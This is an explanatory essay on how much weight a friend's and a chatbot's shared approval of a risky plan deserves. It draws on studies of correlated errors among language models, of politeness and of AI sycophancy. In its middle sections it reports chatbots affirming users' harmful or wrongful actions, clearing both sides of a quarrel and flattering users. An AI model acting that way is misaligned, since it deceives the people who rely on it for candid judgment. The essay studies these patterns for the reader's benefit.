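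A high effective number doesn't by itself make a panel accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, which made different mistakes but also more of them. The eleven had an effective number of 3.83, but their majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models by themselves.

The formula also doesn't carry over neatly to verdicts like "go for it". In the example with shared pressure, the two approvals are worth about 1.12 independent approvals from equally lenient advisors, while two refusals are worth exactly 2 independent refusals (measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that independent evidence adds up). A single correlation number can't capture this difference, because it averages over cases where agreement means little and cases where it means a lot.

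### Why averaging does not remove a shared lean

The ceiling of 1/r exists because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between advisors. Each advisor's error has a part that all advisors share on a given question and a part that is the advisor's own. The individual parts tend to cancel because some advisors guess too high and others too low, so averaging n estimates divides the variance from these parts by n. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging doesn't reduce it. In the formula, r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance.

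A bias that is the same on every question is worse, because the formula doesn't account for it. Suppose the company's true chance of survival is 40%. Ruth's friends all add 20 points out of kindness, and each also has errors of their own with a typical size of 15 points. One friend's estimate will be around 60%, give or take 15. The average of a hundred friends will be around 60%, give or take 1.5, because averaging removes most of their individual errors but none of the 20 points they all added.

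The correlation between these friends' errors could be zero, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together from one question to the next. The formula would then count a hundred friends as a hundred independent advisors, even though all of them are 20 points too high. Broomell and Budescu note that their model of expert correlation also assumes unbiased judges, though they say it could be extended to biased ones.

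If Ruth knew that her friends always add 20 points, she could subtract 20. But if their bias varies with her tone or how bad her year has been, she can correct for it only if she knows how much those things swayed her friends this time.

In the AI stock calls, the three models shared a strong lean toward "buy". In calm markets, when all three gave a call on the same stock, 97% of the calls were unanimous "buys". Zhang found an error correlation of 0.96, which made the three models worth about 1.03 independent advisors. A correlation near 1 is almost inevitable when the models nearly always agree on "buy", because they are then either all right or all wrong. In calm markets, a unanimous "buy" was right about 9 percentage points more often than stocks rose overall. Zhang shows that a strong enough shared lean would reduce this margin to zero.

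An advisor with the opposite bias can cancel out the first advisor's bias, while another with the same bias can't. If Ruth's mother takes 20 points off out of worry, the average of her estimate and Helen's will be about right, although neither estimate is. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, reach a similar conclusion about two experts who know the truth but want to push the decision in a particular direction. Consulting the second expert never helps if both push the same way, but it always helps if they push opposite ways, unless both are extremists. In the model, each expert knows that the other is advising and adjusts for it. Krishna and Morgan grant that a second expert would be useful if neither knew about the other, and Helen may not know that Ruth has asked a chatbot.

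### When dependence helps

Dependence doesn't always make evidence weaker. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, imagine two investigators, Bailey and Campbell, who must judge whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability is 50%, and each investigator alone is wrong 20% of the time, like the candid advisors above. In one version, Bailey sees Campbell's report before writing her own. Pilditch and colleagues assume that this halves her error rate to 10% when Campbell is right and doubles it to 40% when Campbell is wrong.

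Bailey is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of the time, so her report of sabotage, taken alone, is better evidence than an independent one. If Campbell's report says the opposite, the probability of sabotage is 60%, compared with 50% for independent reports, because Bailey saw Campbell's conclusion and rejected it, and she is more likely to reject it when it is wrong. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that dependent reports can support a claim more than independent ones do when one report is missing or the two conflict. Shared pressure had a similar effect in Ruth's case. After a "yes" and a "no", her probability should be 50% if Helen and the chatbot share the pressure, but 27% if they don't.

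Neither result helps Ruth with her two approvals. When Bailey and Campbell agree, dependence lowers the probability of sabotage from 94% to 90%, because Campbell's mistakes mislead Bailey. Suppose instead that Campbell's correct reports halve Bailey's error rate from 20% to 10%, and his wrong ones leave it unchanged. Their agreement then has a ratio of 0.72 ÷ 0.04, or 18, slightly better than the 16 from independent reports. Helen could be in this position if she read the chatbot's reasons and learned from the sound ones, without the unsound ones making her more likely to err. The 200 people whom Pilditch and colleagues surveyed in 2018 expected readers to be less discerning. Their median guesses were that a wrong report would raise Bailey's error rate to 36% and a correct one would lower it only to 15%.

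Agreement can also be stronger evidence when the sources are dependent, if nobody knows how reliable they are. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe a finding by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about repeated tests with one measuring device. Two positive results from different devices usually support a hypothesis more than two from the same device. But a second positive from the same device also makes it more likely that the device works, and sometimes this effect is large enough that the two results from one device give more support.

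For example, suppose a device has a one in five chance of being perfectly accurate, and otherwise gives random results that come out positive 20% of the time. If a hypothesis starts at 50% probability, two positives from the same device raise it to 88%, while one positive from each of two such devices raises it only to 84%. A device giving random results would rarely produce two positives in a row, so getting two is good evidence that the device is accurate.

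The advantage disappears if a broken device usually gives positive results. If its random results are positive 80% of the time, two positives from the same device raise the probability that the hypothesis is true to only 58%, compared with 63% for positives from two different devices. In this model, one device can beat two only if a broken one gives positives less than half the time. An advisor who tells most people "go for it", with or without knowing anything about the plan, doesn't meet that condition, and Ruth would learn little about such an advisor's reliability by hearing it twice.

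## Politeness in friends and in chatbots

The figures for Helen and the chatbot, who approve 60 and 50 of every 100 bad plans, are invented. Finding out whether real friends and chatbots are anywhere near that lenient requires observing them.

### Why people soften a verdict

People often say vague, roundabout or false things in order to be polite, which is odd if the purpose of language is to pass on information. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, explain this as a compromise between three goals. A speaker wants to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across well. In their example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts, and she tends to choose the remark with the highest utility:

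U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pres × U_pres − C

The three ωs are weights, which represent how much Ann cares about each goal. The other terms are:

- U_inf, for informing: the logarithm of the probability that Bob, after hearing the remark, gives to Ann's real rating. Its maximum is zero, when the remark leaves him in no doubt.
- U_soc, for kindness: the number of hearts that Bob will, on average, think Ann gave him.
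- U_pres, for self-presentation: the logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the mixture of honesty and kindness that Ann wants him to see in her.
- C, the cost of a longer remark.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the weights matter. Suppose Ann thinks the poem deserves no hearts. If she says "It was terrible", Bob gives a 90% probability to zero hearts and expects 0.1 hearts on average. "It wasn't terrible" leaves him with a 15% probability of zero hearts and an average of 1.5. "It was amazing" leaves him with 1% and an average of 2.8. Ignoring self-presentation and cost, and splitting all the weight between kindness and information, the utilities are:

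| Weight on kindness | "It was terrible" | "It wasn't terrible" | "It was amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

So a fairly small increase in how much Ann cares about Bob's feelings can move her from telling the blunt truth to evading, and then to lying. She evades only when the weight she puts on kindness is between about 0.56 and 0.68. The goal of self-presentation makes evasion more attractive, because an indirect answer shows Bob that Ann cares about both the truth and his feelings, even when she can't fully serve either.

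To test the model, Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people online. Each read 12 short scenarios like Bob's, which stated how many hearts the speaker felt the work deserved and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants then built the speaker's most likely remark by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and the speaker had both goals, participants strongly favoured negations such as "It wasn't terrible", and used them more than they did for a speaker with only one goal.

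The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices. A version without kindness accounted for 96%, but only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" about truly bad work. By a measure that penalises extra complexity, the full model also explained the data at least 50,000 times better than any rival. When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. Even when the speaker's only stated goal was to inform, the weight for self-presentation was 0.62. If that carries over to real conversations, Helen may say "go for it" as much because of how she wants Ruth to see her as out of concern for Ruth's feelings.

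The model also covers the listener, who may wonder whether Ann was just being nice. If Bob hears "terrible", he can be fairly sure the poem was bad, because Ann wouldn't say that to be kind. "Amazing" leaves him unsure whether the poem was good or Ann was kind. Helen's "no" was more informative than her "yes" for the same reason. A listener who knows how people use "It wasn't terrible" can also recover much of the bad news from it, and in that case the politeness hides little information.

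Ruth has difficulty because she wants a decision. "It's not a terrible idea" would have made her wary, but Helen said "go for it", which either a sincere supporter or a tactful sceptic could say.

The experiment shows how people expect a speaker to balance honesty and kindness when they know the speaker's goals. It doesn't show how often friends choose to be kind, because the instructions set the goal and Ann was only someone who knew a lot about poems. Yoon and colleagues suggest that people might be even more motivated to be polite to a friend, but did not test this.

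People also hold back criticism that would be easy to act on. In a field study for *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022), only 2.6% of people told the person surveying them about a mark on that person's face. Francesca Gino, a co-author, has had other papers retracted over problems with their data, so the figure is better treated as an illustration than as firm evidence. The study also involved strangers. Most people would probably tell a close friend about a smudge, but they might not share doubts about the friend's business partner.

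### How often chatbots approve

The evidence on chatbots includes direct counts of approval. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, four of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven that anyone could download, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 open-ended questions from people seeking advice on personal and social matters
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000, the readers had decided that they were
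- 6,560 statements that describe harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work

Another AI model then classified each reply, and Cheng and colleagues checked its classifications against people's. They counted the replies that explicitly endorsed the person's action or explicitly declined to, and measured what share of these endorsed it.

Across the models, AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, although the readers' verdict was against the writer in every case. They affirmed the harmful actions 47% of the time.

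For the advice questions, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. Cheng and colleagues appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. They label each model's result with its difference from the human baseline, and that baseline was zero on the Reddit posts, so a relative increase couldn't be calculated there. If they meant a relative increase on the advice questions, the models' rate would be about 58%.

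These rates cover only the replies that gave an explicit verdict. The median model gave one on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so a plain "go for it" like Ruth's may be less common than the percentages suggest. But replies without a verdict can also encourage someone. When Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies for their experiments on users, they found that people often took them as implicit approval.

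Approval doesn't have to sound like flattery. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts them but still approves of what they did. A chatbot can also approve of a plan by helping with it. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found that approving replies in both styles made people surer they were in the right. Ruth could therefore discount every compliment in the chatbot's answer and still be swayed by neutral instructions for handing in her notice.

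If the readers' verdict counts as the truth, the Reddit result limits how strong such approval can be as evidence. Even if a chatbot that sides with 51% of the people who were in the wrong also sides with everyone who was in the right, the likelihood ratio of its approval is only 1 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.96. That would raise someone's confidence that they were in the right from 50% to 66%. If the chatbot sided with fewer of the people who were in the right, the ratio would be lower.

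Reddit readers may not be a fair standard. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms and biases, though their result held when they used paid online workers as judges instead. The advice questions have no verdict, and the only comparison is that 39% of human respondents endorsed the action. Some of the gap on these questions could come from strangers being too harsh.

### Where the leniency comes from

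The usual explanation for a chatbot's politeness is the late stage of training in which developers adjust it until its replies score well with raters. Suppose raters choose the more approving of two equally useful replies 55 times in 100. Because the adjustment favours whichever reply has the higher predicted score, it can turn this slight preference into a habit that shows up in most conversations.

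Raters do seem to have such a preference. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated approving replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had 156 people and three AI models write feedback in their own words for scenarios like Bob's poem. Another 156 people compared the results and preferred the AI feedback in 66% of trials, most strongly when the stated aim was to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins could not determine what made people prefer one reply to another, but they suspect that some evaluators ignored the aim and picked whatever sounded nicer.

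In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. Users had complained that it was enthusiastic about any idea they had, even harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings, according to Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider.

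Ratings may not be where most of the tendency starts, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Between learning to predict text and learning from preferences, developers usually have a model imitate a large collection of example answers. On a test of social sycophancy, most of the increase had appeared by the end of that middle stage:

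| Model | After predicting text | After example answers | After learning from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models agreed with users' opinions and whether they gave up correct answers under pressure, which made nine comparisons in all. Learning from preferences raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Models that had learned only to predict text were already prone to accept the assumptions built into a user's statement.

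Yang and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly different training texts produced it. Preferred answers produced it more strongly than rejected ones, as the usual explanation predicts. But the example answers produced it about as strongly as the preference data did, and training included 7 to 43 times as many of them.

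This doesn't rule out an influence from ratings. Larger AI models that had learned from preferences wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have picked up the raters' taste indirectly. The three models are also far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. Still, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*. They fitted Yoon's politeness model to two other open models as these learned from preferences, and found that the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect on the fitted weights than the choice of preference data or training method.

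If much of the chatbot's leniency comes from imitating written answers, it may have learned some of its encouragement from people like Helen, which is one way the two opinions can become dependent.

### Whether newer models are less lenient

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the widest check on newer ones. Conlon and Schwardmann took 30 decision problems from economics, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and wrote two opening messages for each, with the user leaning opposite ways. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which powered leading chatbots in September 2026. Another model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

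All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated change of about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

The two messages describe the same problem and differ only in the user's leaning, so any difference between the replies must come from what the user seems to want. In the main experiment, where 1,500 people chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Still, about 38% of the arguments in an average conversation went against that leaning. A chatbot can therefore be biased toward Ruth's plan and still mention health insurance.

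Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Cheng and colleagues found higher ratings for approving replies, but their participants saw either approval or disapproval of their conduct, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one. People may like some approval but dislike too much flattery, which would give companies a reason to keep chatbots about as lenient as they are.

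Other evidence suggests that the problem is growing. Губайловский reports on work by Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford, who collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models and put the original test questions to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but three had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. Neither this result nor the earlier one shows the tendency shrinking, and both could be right because the tests differ. Models might balance their arguments about an investment much as they did in 2024 but give in more readily on some other kind of question.

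Economic decisions are some way from quarrels and careers. For personal conflicts, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models from 2026 and compared two ways of reaching them. Most researchers use the interface that companies provide for software developers, while people like Ruth use the consumer app, where companies may add instructions of their own. Klem and Peters used Reddit posts again but scored four behaviours: comforting or validating the writer, being indirect, accepting the writer's framing of the situation, and clearing both sides of the same conflict. These are the shares of sycophantic results with all four combined:

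| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 61% |

This measure differs from the one that produced Cheng's 51%, so the table can't show whether approval has risen or fallen since. It does suggest tests through the developer interface often understate how much approval ordinary users get. Klem and Peters think companies' instructions to be warm and supportive may be the reason, but their study couldn't establish this.

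Some of what they counted is tact, as they acknowledge. A reply can be indirect and comforting and still tell the writer to apologise. Accepting the writer's framing is more serious because it treats a one-sided story as the whole story. This was 30 percentage points more common in the ChatGPT app.

A model is most clearly lenient when it clears both sides of a conflict. Klem and Peters took conflicts in which Reddit readers had sided with the writer, and paired each post with a version told by the other person. They asked the models to judge only the person telling the story. A model that clears both has approved of someone the readers thought was at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82% of conflicts through the developer interface and 43% in the app, while ChatGPT did it more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. By the same reasoning as before, an approval from DeepSeek through the developer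 interface has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2, so it is very weak evidence that the person is in the right.

Asking an app again would rarely have exposed the problem. Klem and Peters gave each app every conflict three times, in fresh conversations, and in 91% of cases all three runs gave the same result on whether the app cleared both sides.

### Whether it is the same politeness

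On simple tasks, chatbots' politeness looks much like people's. Zhao and Hawkins gave Yoon's multiple-choice task to a range of models. The small models' choices had little relation to the human answers, but GPT-4o's correlated with them at 0.75. The large model that came closest to the human pattern also preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when the work was poor and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind.

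When the only goal was to be informative about poor work, people often chose "It was bad", while models sometimes chose softer words. In free writing, people hedged less and gave warmer compliments as the work got better, but models kept hedging even about excellent work. A reader used to human manners could therefore mistake a model's hedged praise for a sign of hidden doubts.

Yet the models' feedback, though polite, did reflect quality. Zhao and Hawkins showed evaluators pairs of feedback, either both written by people or both by AI. One piece was written for the rating in the scenario and the other for a different rating. Evaluators picked the matching one about 71% of the time when people had written the feedback and 76% of the time when AI had.

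Murthy and colleagues fitted Yoon's weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Without instructions about goals, the models leaned toward being informative, and more so when they could reason before answering. But instructions changed the models' weights much more than people's. When told to make someone feel good, all three companies' models moved toward a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had proposed as a mark of sycophancy, with a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on informing the listener and actually pleasing them. People with the same goal had put a weight of 0.31 on pleasing the listener, more than under any other goal.

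These results look better for chatbots than Cheng's, probably mainly because both studies gave the models the true rating and asked them only to put it into words. Ruth's chatbot has no rating to work from. It has to form a view of her plan from her account, and it can be lenient at that stage, in the facts it takes for granted or the arguments it selects. Helen, by contrast, may have a clear opinion that she keeps to herself. If so, Ruth could try to draw it out by asking what Helen would really do. Asking a chatbot the same question may only produce another answer based on the same one-sided account.

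Helen and a chatbot also differ in loyalty. Helen takes Ruth's side because Ruth is her friend, and if the founder asked her the same evening whether Ruth was treating him fairly, she would probably still take Ruth's side. A chatbot that tells both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is typing. This difference doesn't matter to Ruth, because she hears only the answers to her own questions.

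When a friend and a chatbot agree, the value of that agreement depends less on where each one's leniency comes from than on whether the same things trigger it. There is some reason to think the triggers are the same. *Social Priors* (2026) cites a finding that assumptions about the user, often unstated, drive sycophancy in language models, and that the most common assumption is that the user wants validation. A tactful friend makes the same assumption from the same signs.

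### Strangers are not friends

None of these comparisons includes a friend. The human standard in Cheng's study comes from Reddit readers and online workers who have never met the person they are judging and lose nothing by being harsh. Friends are probably gentler, so a chatbot may differ much less from Helen than from a forum. Helen could even be less critical than the chatbot, if she would approve of nearly anything Ruth seemed set on.

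More importantly, these studies do not measure how often a friend and a chatbot are wrong together, and we can't work that out from how lenient each of them is. Suppose Helen approves 60 out of 100 bad plans and the chatbot approves 51, the figure from the Reddit posts. If their judgments were independent, they would both approve about 31 of the same plans, but the overlap could be anywhere from 11 to 51. With an overlap of 11, the chatbot would be an excellent check on Helen, rejecting 49 of the 60 bad plans she approved, but with an overlap of 51 it would reject only 9.

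To measure how much the errors of friends and chatbots overlap, researchers would have to record what a friend and a chatbot each advised about the same plans, then find out how the plans went. A smaller study that compared their verdicts on cases with an agreed answer would still narrow the range a good deal. Without either study, the claim that friends and chatbots tend to err together rests on the causes they share, such as hearing only the asker's side and being able to tell what the asker hopes for, and the size of the overlap is unknown.

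### Friends who object

This picture is arguably unfair to friends. Helen has known Ruth for years, so she may remember that Ruth was just as sure about the last big change, and she can notice what Ruth is avoiding and ask about it. A forum reader has only one post to go on, and a chatbot usually has little more than what the user types. So a friend is best placed to correct for a one-sided story, at least when the missing part is about Ruth herself and not the company's accounts.

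A friend also has reasons to be honest that the simplest version of Yoon's model leaves out. In that version, kindness depends only on how good the listener feels about the remark itself. Yoon and colleagues point out that if speakers also thought about the future, this could explain why it is often kind to be informative. Helen will still be Ruth's friend in two years, and she will hear about it if the company fails. Concern for appearances can also make a friend more candid, since in the model a speaker who wants to look honest chooses harsher words than one who simply wants to inform. Some friends value each other partly for saying what others won't.

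How much this helps depends on how often such friends speak up and whether Ruth goes to them. Someone who has more or less decided may choose, without quite meaning to, the friend most likely to be pleased for her. But even occasional objections make a large difference. Suppose Helen's knowledge of Ruth leads her to object to half of the 60 bad plans she would otherwise have approved, while she still approves 90 good ones. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 30, or 3, and should raise Ruth's confidence in the plan from 50% to 75% even without the chatbot. The chatbot's agreement might add very little, because it lacks the knowledge of Ruth's history that made Helen's judgment useful.

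## How alike AI answers are

If Ruth doubts the chatbot's advice, the easiest thing to do is ask again, either in a new conversation or with another company's chatbot. How much she learns depends on how alike AI answers are. They can be alike in three ways:

- One model may give the same answer every time. Ruth then gains almost nothing by asking it again, because she gets the same opinion twice.
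- Different models may agree with each other. Another company's chatbot is then a poor check on the first, to the extent that the two make the same mistakes.
- Many people may receive the same advice, which researchers call homogenization. This doesn't weaken the answer on Ruth's own screen, but other people's opinions may now come from the same source as hers.

### Asking the same chatbot again

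A chatbot that consistently gives the same answer can still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate course put hard problems to OpenAI's models 50 times each. On four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases, and the matching answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but no less accurate. More consistent answers were still somewhat more likely to be right. In a smaller check on a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.7 met the same 80% threshold on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

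Models can be just as consistent about personal conflicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to judge 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. Depending on the model, repeated runs on the same post disagreed in only 4 to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, but retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24%. If Ruth resends her message and gets the same advice, she learns that the chatbot is consistent, but not whether a different account of the job would have changed the advice.

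### Why researchers compare mistakes

Agreement between two different models is harder to interpret, because reliable advisors often agree even when they are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both will be right that often.

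Shared mistakes are more revealing, because the truth can't explain why two models chose the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, they are both right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, and they pick the same wrong option on about 3 of those 10. So when they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on all 1,000 questions and are right on 900. Their agreement is then no better evidence than one model's answer, even though they agree more often.

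### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. They took multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
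|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions had ten options. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate on both leaderboards. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

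More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, but only 2 points higher when the models had the same developer. On Hugging Face, the difference for models with the same developer was larger, at about 7 points.

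The comparison with random answers probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. But a tempting wrong option is still a shared cause of error. If companies like the one Ruth wants to join tend to look better on paper than they are, two chatbots could both approve her plan for that reason, even if their makers built them very differently.

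Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Ding noticed that a few of the science questions seemed ambiguous or wrongly marked. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer appear to share a mistake. This affects accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes.

Goel and colleagues used a different measure, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

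CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their CAPA is (0.9 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would.

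CAPA also accounts for how strongly each model favours each option. If one model is split 51–49 between two options and another is split 49–51, their top answers differ, but CAPA gives them almost the same score as two models that are both split 51–49.

By this measure too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. So if Ruth pastes the first chatbot's reply into a second and asks whether it is sound, the second may approve it partly because it tends to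 make the same mistakes.

### Newer models and different companies

The same pattern appears in models from 2026. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers. On a mix of fairly easy tests, errors correlated at 0.53 on average between models from the same developer and at 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

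Chen then expanded the pool to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of chatbots predicted that all 67 would fail about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of the problems may have been faulty, but Chen found a similar excess on programming tasks. Correlations between pairs can therefore understate how often a large group of chatbots will all be wrong.

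Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli estimated that ten people doing the same tasks would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the task. This comparison probably favours people, because the "correct" answers were the majority votes of human annotators, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have been treated as correct.

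Two models whose errors are less correlated may still make nearly as many mistakes together. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. They read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

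The reason is that this share depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

share both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. The share that both accept is 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. But if the model from the other family is less accurate and accepts 30%, the share that both accept rises to 10.8%, despite the lower correlation. Ruth could therefore be worse off consulting a chatbot from a different family if it is less accurate.

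Asking another company's chatbot is still a better check than asking the same one twice. In this example, a model that exactly repeats itself would accept the same 20% of false claims both times. Chen also found that when models were about equally good, a group of different models did better than repeated answers from one model.

### Answers without an answer key

When Ruth hears "go for it," nobody can yet tell whether the advice is right. For questions like hers, researchers usually measure how alike the answers are by comparing their wording, verdicts or general approach.

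The best-known study of wording, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Another program turned each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It then compared the lists to score the similarity of each pair of answers, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

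Random pairs are a weak comparison because they mostly answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the same answers and compared pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as two short sentences about time, one using a river metaphor and the other a thief metaphor. These pairs already had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with the 61% that the original study reported for one model's answers, so some of the sameness remains even against this stronger comparison.

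Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80% of the metaphors for time written by 15 newer models used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their metaphors may be no more varied than the models'. Neither study measured how much human answers to the same requests vary.

Answers with similar wording can also give different advice. "Take the job" and "don't take the job" could get a high similarity score because they are about the same thing, so comparing verdicts is a better way to study Ruth's problem.

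On ethical questions with fairly clear answers, models agree with each other slightly more than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same label 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for human annotators. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also reports strong agreement among five leading models, which disagreed mostly about scenarios that philosophers also dispute.

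Chatbots often disagree with each other on disputed questions, where people may be more likely to want a second opinion. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) selected the 1,000 posts that had most divided r/AmITheAsshole's readers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the same first verdict from five options on 66% of the posts. Each agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 53%.

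Much of this disagreement came from differences in leniency. GPT-4.1 put the blame entirely on the other person in about 80% of the posts, compared with a little over half for Claude and Gemini. Approval from Claude or Gemini may therefore be better evidence than approval from GPT-4.1, at least on this kind of question.

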